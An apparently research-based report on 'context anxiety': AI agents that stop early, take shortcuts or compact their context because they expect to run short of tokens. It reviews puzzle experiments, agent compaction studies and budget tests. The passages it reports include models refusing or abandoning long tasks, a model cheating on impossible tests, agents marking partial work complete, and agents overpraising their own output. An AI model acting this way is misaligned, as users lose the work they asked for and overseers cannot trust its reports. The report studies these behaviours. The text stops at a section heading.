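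The Fable 5.1 guide similarly distinguishes the limit on a single response from the length of the session. At the highest effort settings, which allow more reasoning, the model may draft a long document in its reasoning and then write it out again as the reply. Anthropic suggests telling the model the actual response limit, which will cut the document short if reached, and explaining that both drafts count towards it. Anthropic's prompt also instructs the model not to stop because of the session's length, which won't cut the document short.

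If the countdown is hidden, the harness must save work and compact the history without the model's help, as with Cognition's workaround. The model can also still estimate how much space is left. A fixed reassurance in the prompt is risky too, because "You have ample context remaining" may be true after 20,000 tokens but false after 190,000, unless the harness compacts the history in between.

These pages show how Anthropic designed its signals and what it thinks customers should be warned about, but not how often agents stop early. Anthropic calls context-budget concern rare in Fable 5 but gives no count of sessions, and it has a commercial reason to call its models' faults rare.

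It is also uncertain whether a countdown is the usual trigger, because developers may be more likely to display one in the longest sessions, where other things could lead a model to wrap up, including a context window that is actually nearly full.

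## Puzzle experiments on models that give up early

The developers' reports don't show how often models stop because they expect to run short of tokens. To count such cases, a researcher needs a task whose full answer has a known length, so they can check whether it would have fit within the token limit. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is one such task. The player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

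With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The player moves all the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest one, then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so three disks need 7 moves and twelve need 4,095. The same method works for any number of disks, so a model can have the right method for a large puzzle and still treat the answer as too long to write.

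### The 2025 dispute

The Tower of Hanoi became controversial before anyone used the term context anxiety. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave it and three other puzzles to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight or nine disks. As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning at first, then less as they approached the point of collapse, even though most runs were far below the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

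Critics thought the models had cut their answers short only because the full answers would be so long. Lawrence Chan repeated the Hanoi test for a blog post, *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm and then printed a wrong list of moves without working it out. Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try. Chan considered this good judgment, since a person would also rather write a script than write out 1,023 moves by hand.

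In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) calculated that at ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk answer takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the models' 64,000-token limit, but a thirteen-disk answer doesn't. Most models collapsed before nine disks, which would need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen suggested that the models might be "poorly calibrated" about their own limits and stop too soon, which is close to what Cognition described in Devin three months later. Several models also did well at fifteen disks when asked for a short program that prints the moves, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure. The comment calls for caution because Claude Opus did most of the writing, the first version got its token arithmetic wrong, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen had intended it as a joke.

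In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks and replied that the models made their first mistake early. With ten disks, it typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves, whereas a model that ran out of room would go wrong at the end of the list. Giving the models the algorithm didn't help.

This is a good argument against the claim that the models hit the limit, but a weaker one against the claim that they expected to hit it. In Chan's runs, Claude had given up on working out the moves before it printed the first one, so an error could appear anywhere in the list. But accuracy was already falling at seven and eight disks, and Chan reports complaints about tokens only from nine, so expecting to run out of tokens probably doesn't explain the whole collapse.

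Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also fail with eight disks. But he argued that a machine should manage it, because people invented computers to do that kind of tedious work. His argument addresses whether a refusal counts as a failure but doesn't explain why the model refuses.

Two later papers tried to determine the role of token limits. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens, found that no answer was cut off at the limit, and concluded that the limit was not the main obstacle. But a model that stops early to avoid the limit would also produce no cut-off answers. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro shortened its answers in the same way. It suggested that the model does this because it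 predicts that the full answer won't fit, or possibly because it predicts that the task is beyond its abilities. Answer length can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to look at what the model writes about its reasons.

### Six models and 270 puzzles

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this systematically in *Lost in Context*, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They asked six models to write out their reasoning and then the full list of moves, one per line. Other language models, acting as judges, searched the reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long, impractical or infeasible to write out.

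The study flags an answer if its reasoning contains such a statement. It classes a failure as "anxiety-driven" if the model abandoned the task while claiming to lack the resources for it, and as "capability-driven" if the model tried and got it wrong. A flagged answer can be correct, because a model may write that the task is too long and then finish it anyway.

The experiment used 270 puzzles, 30 for each of nine sizes. The main text gives the sizes as every number of disks from 2 to 12, which would make 330 puzzles, but according to an appendix, the team skipped nine and eleven disks to save resources. Running six models on every puzzle would have given 1,620 answers, but some calls to the models failed, leaving 1,585 usable answers. The puzzles of each size are close variants with different names for the pegs, so they amount to fewer than 30 independent tests.

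Other figures are also inconsistent. The appendix gives some models an accuracy of 98% or 99% at a single size, but with 30 attempts the closest possible scores are 97% and 100%. Its accuracies also imply at least 1,050 correct answers among the usable ones, but the analysis of correct answers covers only 1,007. The team may have averaged several attempts to get the accuracies and left answers without a token count out of the analysis, but the paper doesn't explain either discrepancy.

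### Whether the answers would have fitted

Each line of an answer gives one move, such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg B". Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that a line takes about 13 tokens for most of the models and about 25 for the two Claude models, which divide text into tokens differently. Multiplying the tokens per line by the number of moves gives the approximate length of the full answer.

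| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 13 per move | Tokens at 25 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 403 | 775 |
| 8 | 255 | 3,315 | 6,375 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13,299 | 25,575 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 53,235 | 102,375 |

The models' output limits ranged from 60,000 to 128,000 tokens, so every answer for up to ten disks would have fitted easily. The paper says the twelve-disk answers would have fitted too, but by its own estimates they would have exceeded the Claude models' limit of 64,000. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, with limits of 60,000, would have had fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning after writing a twelve-disk answer.

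If each move takes 25 tokens, as estimated, a Claude model that declines a twelve-disk puzzle because the solution won't fit is correct. But the estimate may be too high, because the appendix lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 as solving 2% of the twelve-disk puzzles, which would be impossible within 64,000 tokens at 25 per move.

### How many failures the judges flagged

The models differed widely in how often they failed with a complaint about length.

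| Model | Failures classed as anxiety-driven | Average accuracy | Output limit in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% | 60,000 |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 74% | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% | 65,536 |

The figure for Sonnet 3.7 fits Chan's replication, in which the same model made the same complaint about the same puzzle. Some of the failures behind that figure may have been justified refusals. The accuracies imply that Sonnet 3.7 failed about 86 times, with about 63 of those failures classed as anxiety-driven. It solved none of the 30 twelve-disk puzzles, and the paper reports that it refused nearly all of the hardest ones. Excluding those 30 puzzles would lower the anxiety-driven share of its failures to about 59%, still a majority.

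Cognition coined the term "context anxiety" for Sonnet 4.5, yet that model has one of the lowest shares here. One likely reason is that Sonnet 4.5 rushed in Devin when its context window was filling up after a long run, whereas each puzzle begins with an almost empty window. The puzzle also involves no tool calls, so the model doesn't receive the running token count that Anthropic provides after them.

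The detection method may also miss the behaviour. If Sonnet 4.5 takes a shortcut in the puzzle, as it did in Devin, but doesn't mention length, the judges have nothing to flag and the failure counts as capability-driven. Sonnet 4.5 apparently tended not to mention length. Only about eight of its failures were counted as anxiety-driven, although it failed nearly all 30 twelve-disk puzzles, where a complaint about space might well have been correct.

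Comparing the two models also gives a reason to doubt that the complaints lowered accuracy much. Sonnet 4.5 complained far less than Sonnet 3.7, but its average accuracy was only four points higher. It seems to have attempted many of the puzzles that Sonnet 3.7 gave up on and gotten most of them wrong. The models differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but Sonnet 3.7 might have failed many of the puzzles it abandoned anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complained least, was the least accurate of the six.

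### How reliable the flags are

The prompt instructs the judges to flag any statement that a full answer would be impractical to list, as well as statements about a shortage of tokens. A model that stops only to spare the reader 1,000 lines of moves would therefore count as anxious, even with plenty of tokens left.

The paper is also unclear about whether a single judge or a panel did the judging. The method section describes a panel of models, but according to an appendix, the main results used a single judge and a panel of six was a later check. The same appendix then describes the panel's average as the default for the rest of the paper. The panel consisted of the six models under test, so each one helped judge its own reasoning. Pairs of judges agreed 77.9% of the time.

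Three people also labelled 50 of the reasoning texts. Their agreement with each other was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so people evidently find the boundary hard to draw too. The panel came close to that level, agreeing with their consensus at 0.42. It missed 20.0% of the texts that the people had flagged and wrongly flagged 21.2% of the rest.

That second error rate is higher than the anxiety-driven share for either Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini. The judges must have raised false alarms less often with those two models than in the sample, or the shares would be larger. But false alarms could still account for all of both models' flagged failures. The shares for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 are too large to be explained by false alarms alone, and they are the best evidence in the study that some models give up while complaining about length.

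### Overestimating the length of an answer

Igbinedion and colleagues propose that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. They test this with a ratio:

token ratio = estimated tokens ÷ actual tokens

A ratio of 1 means the estimate is exact, and a higher ratio means the model overestimates. The team replaced the top and bottom 1% of ratios with the nearest remaining value so that a few wild guesses wouldn't dominate the average.

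Models overestimated the number of tokens needed by about 24% in flagged answers and underestimated it by about 19% in the others. For an answer that takes 3,315 tokens, they would estimate about 4,100 if it was flagged and 2,700 if it wasn't. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

However, the team asked for the estimate after the model had finished. They showed the model its own solution and asked how many tokens the final answer took, excluding the reasoning. This tests how well a model can count the tokens in a text it can see, while the decision to give up depends on a forecast. The team argues that the later estimate reflects how much effort the model perceived, which may be true, but they didn't compare this estimate with one made in advance.

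Stopping early could also cause the high ratio, rather than result from it. Suppose a model writes the first 100 moves of a ten-disk solution and stops. Because the prompt describes the model as an expert on the tokens "required to output the solution", it may estimate the length of the complete solution when asked for a count, which would raise the ratio.

An error of 24% is also too small to explain most of the refusals. With that error, DeepSeek R1 would estimate a ten-disk answer at about 16,500 tokens instead of 13,300, both far below its limit of 60,000. The error would matter only at twelve disks, where it would raise the estimate from 53,000 tokens to 66,000, which is over the limit. A model that gives up at ten disks would have to make a much larger error than average or believe that its limit is much lower than it is. The second explanation is plausible because Cognition found that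 Sonnet 4.5 underestimates the tokens it has left, but *Lost in Context* did not measure the models' estimates of their limits.

### Accuracy and length of flagged answers

A simple comparison of flagged and unflagged answers would mislead, because models complain most about large puzzles, which they would often fail anyway. Igbinedion and colleagues therefore use a regression with fixed effects:

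accuracy = α + β × flag + model effect + disk effect + error

The flag is 1 if the judges found a complaint and 0 if they didn't. The model effect accounts for some models being better at the puzzle overall, and the disk effect accounts for larger puzzles being harder for all models. β is then the remaining difference between flagged and unflagged answers.

Flagged answers were correct 15.3 percentage points less often (β = −0.153). Based on the standard error, the plausible range is roughly 10 to 20 points. In a second regression, on correct answers only, the flagged ones took 2,323 more tokens, or 54% more than the baseline.

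The paper treats the first figure as the effect of context anxiety on accuracy, but the researchers didn't assign the complaints at random. Confusion during an attempt may cause a model both to complain and to fail. The regression also assumes that an extra disk makes the puzzle harder by the same amount for every model. But when the puzzle went from seven disks to eight, Sonnet 3.7 lost 33 points and o4 Mini lost 22. If a model complains most at the sizes where it does unusually badly, β will include some of that difference. In a stronger design, the researchers would give one model the same puzzle many times and change only the limit they state.

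The extra length of correct answers may have a simpler explanation. Judges have more text in which to find a complaint when the reasoning is longer, so longer reasoning could be flagged more often even if the complaints had no effect on length.

Another result fits poorly with the idea that models give up early. Among the incorrect answers, the flagged ones used more tokens than the others, but models that stop "before any genuine attempt is made", as the paper puts it, should use fewer. Many of the flagged failures may have come from models that worked for a long time, complained at some point and failed anyway. The comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty, so the higher token use could also be because more of the flagged failures were on hard puzzles.

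The team repeated the test on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid with blocked cells. They used 240 grids per model, from 5×5 to 12×12, and again found that flagged answers were less accurate. But here the correct flagged answers were shorter than the others, whereas the Tower of Hanoi result was the reverse. The paper nevertheless says the two tasks show the same pattern.

The grid task also seems poorly suited to studying worries about answer length. The paper's estimate of about 7,000 tokens for the largest answers assumes that the model prints the whole grid after every move. But the prompt asks for only one line per move, such as "Move UP", and the longest path has 24 moves. If a model did describe such an answer as too long, the model's length estimate was off by far more than 24%.

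### Fine-tuning on answers without complaints

If models learn to give up, further training might change the habit. Igbinedion and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They collected Tower of Hanoi solutions from that model and several stronger ones, and kept only the correct solutions that contained no complaint about length. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on the reasoning in these solutions but not the lists of moves, so that it would learn an approach instead of memorizing answers.

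The main test used puzzles with an odd number of disks, while the training examples had an even number. The complaint rate fell from 5% to 2% with three disks, from 28% to 12% with five, and from 63% to 34% with seven.

As a control, the team trained a second copy on the same amount of data with the complaints left in. The published percentages match the following numbers of correct answers, assuming 30 puzzles in each row.

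| Test | Original model | Trained without complaints | Trained on all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 5×5 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Grid, 7×7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 9×9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the Tower of Hanoi, the filtered training gained three correct answers out of 90, which could easily be chance. The two trained copies differed more at five disks, where the filtered copy solved 25 puzzles and the control solved 14. This suggests that the choice of examples matters, but the complaints may not be the reason. Some models complain much more than others, so removing examples with complaints also changes which models the examples come from and perhaps how hard the puzzles are. The paper compares only one trained copy of each kind, and the gap might be different if the training were repeated.

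Some of the benefit carried over to the grids, a task the model hadn't trained on. On the smallest grids, the model went from one correct answer to nine. But the control reached seven, so most of that gain came from training on correct reasoning of any kind. Worry about length is also unlikely to have caused the original failures on these grids, because the answer has only ten moves.

The training removed the statements that the judges look for, so a lower complaint rate could mean only that the model has learned not to write complaints. The length of its answers suggests that its behaviour also changed. After training, the model wrote up to 38,000 tokens of reasoning even when it failed, whereas the original had often given up.

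At seven disks, the trained model complained roughly half as often but still got 28 of 30 puzzles wrong, so its persistence gave the user a long wrong answer instead of an early warning. Igbinedion and colleagues caution that more willing models need safeguards against overconfidence. The method also requires access to a model's weights or a fine-tuning service, and enough tasks with answers that a program can check. A company that builds agents on someone else's model may have neither, and would have to rely on prompts or changes to its harness.

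### From one long answer to an agent's run

In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, a model has to write its whole solution in a single answer, without tools. Chan points out that an agent given the same puzzle could write a short program and run it. An agent can also save its progress to a file, or compact its history early and continue. A model's refusal to write 4,095 moves in one answer is therefore weak evidence that it would abandon a coding job that it can do in stages.

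The puzzle also makes estimating easier, because a model can calculate the length of a Hanoi solution exactly from the number of disks. The agent that migrates the shop to a new payment provider has to guess how long the next test log will be and whether the tests will pass the first time. Its errors could be much larger than the 24% in the puzzle, and they could go in either direction.

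## Experiments on agents working within a limited context

The harness usually decides when to compact an agent's history, so an ordinary run doesn't show when the model would choose to do it. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let the model decide. They found that some models compact long before they need to, and they call this context anxiety too.

### Letting the model decide when to compact

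The experiment used NOOA, an open-source harness from NVIDIA, and compared two ways of managing context. In the harness-driven version, the harness summarized the earlier history when the context reached 80% of its limit. It kept the original instructions and the ten most recent events, such as tool calls and their results. In the model-driven version, the model could replace any stretch of its history with a summary. The harness archived the original text so the model could retrieve it later.

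In the shop migration, the agent has finished with eight of the twelve files, and their text takes up 40,000 tokens. With model-driven compaction, the agent could replace that text with a short list of its changes and keep the new provider's documentation word for word. A harness that always keeps the last ten events selects material by how recent it is, regardless of what the agent still needs.

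In the model-driven version, the model saw a live indicator of how full its context was and had an instruction to consider compacting only once usage reached 85%. When the text came close to the limit, the harness also added a "context-pressure" warning to the request.

Devoto and colleagues set context limits from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The harness enforced them by deleting the oldest events when a request was too long and trying again. After three failures, it counted the run as a wrong answer. The small limits simulated longer tasks, which would fill a larger window in the same way, although the researchers acknowledge that a short task in a small window doesn't have every property of a long one.

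The experiments tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on two kinds of work. In the first, the agent answered 90 questions about US federal receipts and expenditures by searching a large collection of documents. In the second, the agent entered 22 machine-learning competitions, where it wrote and debugged code and then submitted predictions.

### What the models gained

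GPT-6.1 Sol benefited most from managing its own context. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it answered 56% of the document questions correctly, compared with 21% when the harness managed the context. Kimi also did better at small limits, and DeepSeek improved less. Opus did worse than with the harness until the limit was large enough that the two methods performed about equally. In the competitions, the differences were much smaller and appeared only at the tightest limits, probably because those tasks need less text.

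GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek compacted their context in 42% to 53% of tasks, but Opus did so in only 4%. GPT removed the most text per compaction, typically shrinking the next request by a factor of 3.7. It retrieved archived material after 19% of its compactions, so it sometimes removed text it still needed.

Compacting more often can reduce how much text the service has to process. At the 32,000-token limit, Kimi processed 41% fewer input tokens than with the harness and scored slightly higher (43% against 41%). The saving in money may be smaller, because a service can reuse its earlier processing of a text only up to the first change and has to process everything after it again. Devoto and colleagues built a prototype that also reuses the unchanged text after an edit. It reduced this processing by 4% to 15% per request, but they tried it with only one open model and didn't measure the effect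 on cost or waiting time.

Other developers are experimenting with similar controls. According to Devoto and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex has an experimental mode in which the model can choose to reset its context by starting a fresh window. *CTXAgent* (2026) describes a harness that prompts the model to judge which text is relevant to the work ahead. The harness also hides results based on their age, but only as a fallback.

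### Compacting before it is necessary

To see when the models would compact on their own, Devoto and colleagues removed the 85% instruction. They recorded how full the context was at the first compaction in each task and took the median.

| Model | Limit in tokens | First compaction with the instruction | First compaction without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | 84% full | 29% full |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% full | 40% full |
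| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% full |

Without the instruction, Kimi typically started compacting after about 37,000 tokens, with 91,000 still free. Opus started after about 20,000. GPT's timing changed less.

The change in the median exaggerates the effect on any single task because each median includes only tasks where the model compacted, so the two medians cover different sets of tasks. For example, with the instruction and a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi should finish a 60,000-token task without compacting, which leaves the task out of the median. Without the instruction, Kimi may compact at 37,000 tokens, and the task would then be included. Even so, without the instruction, these models often compact with most of the window empty.

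Early compaction probably lowered the scores of two models. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek without the instruction scored about 8 points lower than when the harness managed the context, which would be about seven fewer correct answers on a set of 90 questions. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. The comparison changes both who manages the context and when compaction starts, so timing may not explain the whole loss. But the two methods' scores grew closer as the limits increased, which makes early compaction the more likely cause.

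Opus compacted earliest and lost no measurable accuracy, so timing can't be the only factor. Kimi and DeepSeek also retrieved archived text least often, after 7% and 3% of their compactions. They may have lost accuracy because they relied on summaries when they should have checked the originals, but this is a guess based on only four models.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for compaction, includes a case that shows how a summary can do this kind of damage. An agent was trying to identify a school from several clues and found one that matched two clues but contradicted two others. The original agent continued its search for another 31 actions. When new runs started from summaries written by twelve different models, the summaries from ten of the models led mostly to wrong answers, after 2 to 22 actions. The two fastest wrong answers followed summaries that presented the school as the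 answer, for instance under the heading "Answer Identified". Such an agent stops because it has read that the work is done, not because it is worried about space.

Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may explain the early compaction. Kimi's developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Attempts that exceeded their token budget scored −1. This penalty may have taught Kimi to save tokens even when it has plenty, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

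The penalty applied to long attempts, not full context windows, so it would reward finishing quickly more directly than compacting early. It might also reward early compaction, depending on how the developers counted tokens, because writing a summary uses tokens too. Devoto and colleagues mention no such penalty for DeepSeek or Opus, which also compacted early.

Some researchers deliberately train agents to respect a budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt that reports the remaining tokens after every step and tells the agent to stay strictly within its total. A model trained this way might treat any countdown as binding, including one that a harness shows only for information. To test the training explanation, researchers would need to train two copies of one model, one with the penalty and one without, and compare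 when each compacts its context or stops.

### How Opus 5.5 responded to a warning

Another result from the same experiment is closer to what Cognition saw in Devin, although Devoto and colleagues don't call it context anxiety. With a 64,000-token limit, they followed each run from the first context-pressure warning until the model either compacted or gave a final answer. Opus gave an answer in most cases, while the other models mostly compacted, often after some preparation. GPT, for example, read the compaction tool's instructions first in 69% of cases.

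Opus did have little room left in its context, unlike the model in Devin, which rushed with plenty to spare. If Opus had already found the figures it needed, answering was also the most efficient way to finish. If it still had documents to check, it stopped too early despite reading the indicator correctly. It could have made more room instead, which the 85% instruction allowed by that point.

Devoto and colleagues don't report how many of these answers were correct or how much research remained, so we can't tell from the result which description fits. Opus's lower scores at small limits suggest that some of its answers came too soon. Failing to compact could also have lowered those scores because the harness deletes the oldest events when a request is too long, and those events may have contained evidence that Opus needed.

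The result also depends on the prompt. Without the 85% instruction, Opus compacted regularly, so it could use the tool. The instruction may have made Opus put off compacting until the warning appeared, when answering seemed simpler.

Anthropic's reports that context anxiety faded with Opus 4.5 came from a harness that compacted the history automatically, and Anthropic doesn't mention showing the model any warnings. Opus 5.5, a later model, still tends to finish when a harness warns it that the context is nearly full. Newer models may no longer rush on their own but still wrap up when warned. That would fit Anthropic's advice to hide the remaining context from Fable 5. It would also mean that a developer can bring the behaviour back by adding a warning to a harness that worked well without one.

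This evidence suggests that developers using Opus 5.5 with a small context window are safer letting the harness compact the history. They could also reword the warning as an instruction to compact and continue, but Devoto and colleagues don't report testing different warnings.

### Three behaviours with the same name

Devoto and colleagues take the term "context anxiety" from Igbinedion and colleagues, whose work they describe as a study of models that misjudge how many tokens they have left. That description fits Cognition's report better than it fits the puzzle study, which measured estimates of an answer's length. The three groups also counted different behaviours.

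| Source | What counted as context anxiety | What the model could see | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Taking shortcuts or leaving work unfinished with room to spare | Unknown | The model may have thought a partial result was enough |
| Igbinedion and colleagues | Failing a puzzle after writing that the answer would be too long | No running count | The model may have wanted to spare the reader a long list |
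| Devoto and colleagues | Compacting with much of the window free | A live indicator | A shorter text reduces context rot and can cost less |

An agent that compacts at 29% and then finishes its task correctly would count as anxious in the last study, but it wouldn't have the problem Cognition described. The rates from one study therefore can't confirm or contradict those from another, and early compaction by Kimi doesn't show that Kimi abandons work.

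Early compaction also fits the definition of context anxiety least well, because the models in NOOA could see exactly how full the context was. They may have greatly overestimated how much text the task would need, or they may have learned to keep their context short. Only the first explanation would involve a mistaken belief about whether the task would fit.

### Changing the stated budget

A more direct test is to tell an agent that it has few tokens, without enforcing the limit, and see whether it does worse. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) included this condition in an experiment on repairing short programs. An agent received a faulty program and submitted a corrected version. The harness ran hidden tests and reported only how many had passed, and the agent could try again for up to ten turns.

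The main experiment used 136 tasks and an open model, qwen3-coder-30B, which attempted each task four times in each of five conditions.

| Condition | Sentence added to the prompt | Real limit in tokens | Runs solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 40,000 | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Stated but not enforced | A budget of 1,532 tokens | 40,000 | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Enforced silently | None | 1,532 | 53.5% | 630 |
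| Enforced with a neutral sentence | A remark that the task is part of a batch | 1,532 | 60.7% | 602 |
| Enforced and stated | A budget of 1,532 tokens | 1,532 | 57.9% | 609 |

With the false budget, the agent used on average six times as many tokens as the prompt allowed, and its success rate was 2.9 percentage points higher than the baseline. That gain may have nothing to do with budgets, because adding an irrelevant sentence to the silently enforced condition raised success by 7.2 points. Nabi and colleagues didn't test a neutral sentence without a tight limit, so the budget sentence might have done slightly worse than a neutral one there too.

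Telling the agent about the limit didn't help when the limit was real. Its solve rate was 2.8 percentage points lower than with the neutral sentence, which could be chance (the 95% interval runs from −6.2 to +0.7). At a tighter limit, it was 4.2 points lower, with an interval from −8.1 to −0.2. In a smaller test, showing the remaining tokens in the prompt on every turn made almost no difference (58.0% with the countdown and 58.7% with a neutral message).

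These results are evidence against the idea that any low stated budget makes any model cut corners. They are weaker evidence about models that quit early, because the harness gave the agent no way to declare itself finished. A run ended when the program passed the tests, the agent reached a limit or it sent three replies without code. An agent that would have said "good enough" in Devin received another test result and another turn. The tasks were also short, and the model was much weaker than Opus 5.5. Nabi and colleagues warn that larger models, which follow instructions differently, may react differently to a stated budget.

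*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) used much larger jobs, with a stated budget of 5 million tokens. The harness stopped 21 of the 60 runs when they used up the budget. The researchers repeated those 21 with the same stated budget but no cut-off, and concluded that poor tracking of the budget explained some of the weak results but not all. In the other 39 runs, the agents marked the task as complete themselves. One of them handed in a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, about 99% of its budget, so a shortage of tokens is an unlikely reason for stopping unless the agent had badly misread the figure.

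Agents also stop when they haven't been given a budget. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play computer games and could keep improving them with no stated limit or deadline. When a program's results hadn't levelled off, the agent tended to stop after a length of transcript typical of its model. The researchers call this length an "effective transcript budget", but they use the term only to predict when an agent will stop and don't claim that the model keeps such a count. This tendency may come from training, as Devoto and colleagues suspect for Kimi. A developer who hides every countdown may therefore still see agents stop early.

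More information about the budget can even make an agent work longer. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) limited how many tool calls agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro could make when answering difficult questions from the web. An ordinary agent's accuracy levelled off at 30.7% at a limit of 30 calls, and it didn't use up larger limits. A second design, which tracked its budget and checked its answers, made use of the extra calls, and its accuracy rose from 29.8% with three calls to 37.4% with 200. The checking may have contributed as much as the tracking.

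Some agents make the opposite mistake and continue when they should stop. *BAGEN* (2026) asked models during a task whether they could still finish within the budget. The models were consistently too optimistic and recognized failure late. Stopping a run as soon as the model predicted failure saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A remedy that makes an agent ignore its budget would lose this saving.

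None of these experiments repeats the situation in Devin, where a capable model was deep into a long job and free to stop.

### Internal activity as tokens run out

Researchers can also look for a reaction in the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Cognition found context anxiety. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write short stories about characters with that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity on the stories and found the pattern that distinguished each emotion from the rest. They call these patterns emotion vectors and can measure how active each one is as the model reads or writes any other text.

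Sofroniew and colleagues give an example from a long session in Claude Code. The model's reasoning includes the words "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient." At that point the "desperate" vector becomes more active and the "happy" vector less active. They take this to suggest that the model associates a limited token budget with negative reactions.

This single passage can't show how often the reaction occurs, because the team chose its short examples from transcripts that ranked highest for a particular vector. It also isn't an example of context anxiety. In the next sentence the model writes that it will continue with the remaining tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many tokens it had left.

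The paper shows that the "desperate" vector can change what the model does in other situations. In one test, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed the vector and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. Some of the cheating runs showed no sign of desperation in the text. The paper reports no test of whether the vector also makes an agent take shortcuts when tokens run low. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the company's summary of the work, also stresses that none of this shows whether a model feels anything.

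### A small follow-up on Sonnet 4.5

The self-published post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* looked for the effect in ordinary use. Its author sent 250 requests to Sonnet 4.5 for about $20, using Claude Code to help design the experiment and score the results. The post reports that under pressure the model "silently degrades" its work 20% to 44% of the time, meaning that the result was wrong or incomplete but the text showed no sign of stress.

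The 44% comes from runs in which the service capped every answer at 250 tokens but the model's input didn't mention the cap. The model wrote answers of normal length, and 82% of them were cut off. It couldn't have been reacting to a limit that wasn't in its input, so these failures aren't evidence for or against context anxiety.

The 20% comes from runs in which the real task followed 15 or 25 earlier exchanges about coding. Four of the five kinds of task were unaffected. The fifth, writing code from a description, failed every time after 25 exchanges, which alone would produce a 20% rate. The post's account of the figure, two failures in ten runs, doesn't match this. In these runs the model tended to write its test cases as prose instead of runnable code, possibly imitating the style of the earlier exchanges, which the author had written in advance.

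A lack of context space is unlikely to be the cause here either. In another condition, the author put 150,000 tokens of irrelevant text before the task, enough to fill three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's standard context window, and the model's accuracy didn't fall.

In the post's most useful condition, the prompt told the model that it had about 500 tokens left and should be efficient, although the real limit was much higher. The model got every task right, as it did in the control runs without pressure, but its plans were about a third shorter relative to its code. The instruction to be efficient could have shortened the plans on its own. The tasks were also easy for the model, and harder ones might have revealed a loss of accuracy.

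## Agents that praise their own work, and the use of a separate evaluator

An agent with plenty of room left in its context window can still stop too early because it thinks its work is good enough. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), a post for Anthropic, treats this as a separate fault from context anxiety. It reports that agents asked to assess their own work confidently praised it even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was clearest in visual design, because no test can show whether a page looks polished or generic. Agents also showed poor judgment on some tasks whose results a program can check. The post doesn't compare the agents' grades with a person's, so it shows that agents overrate their work but not by how much.

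### Features marked complete without testing

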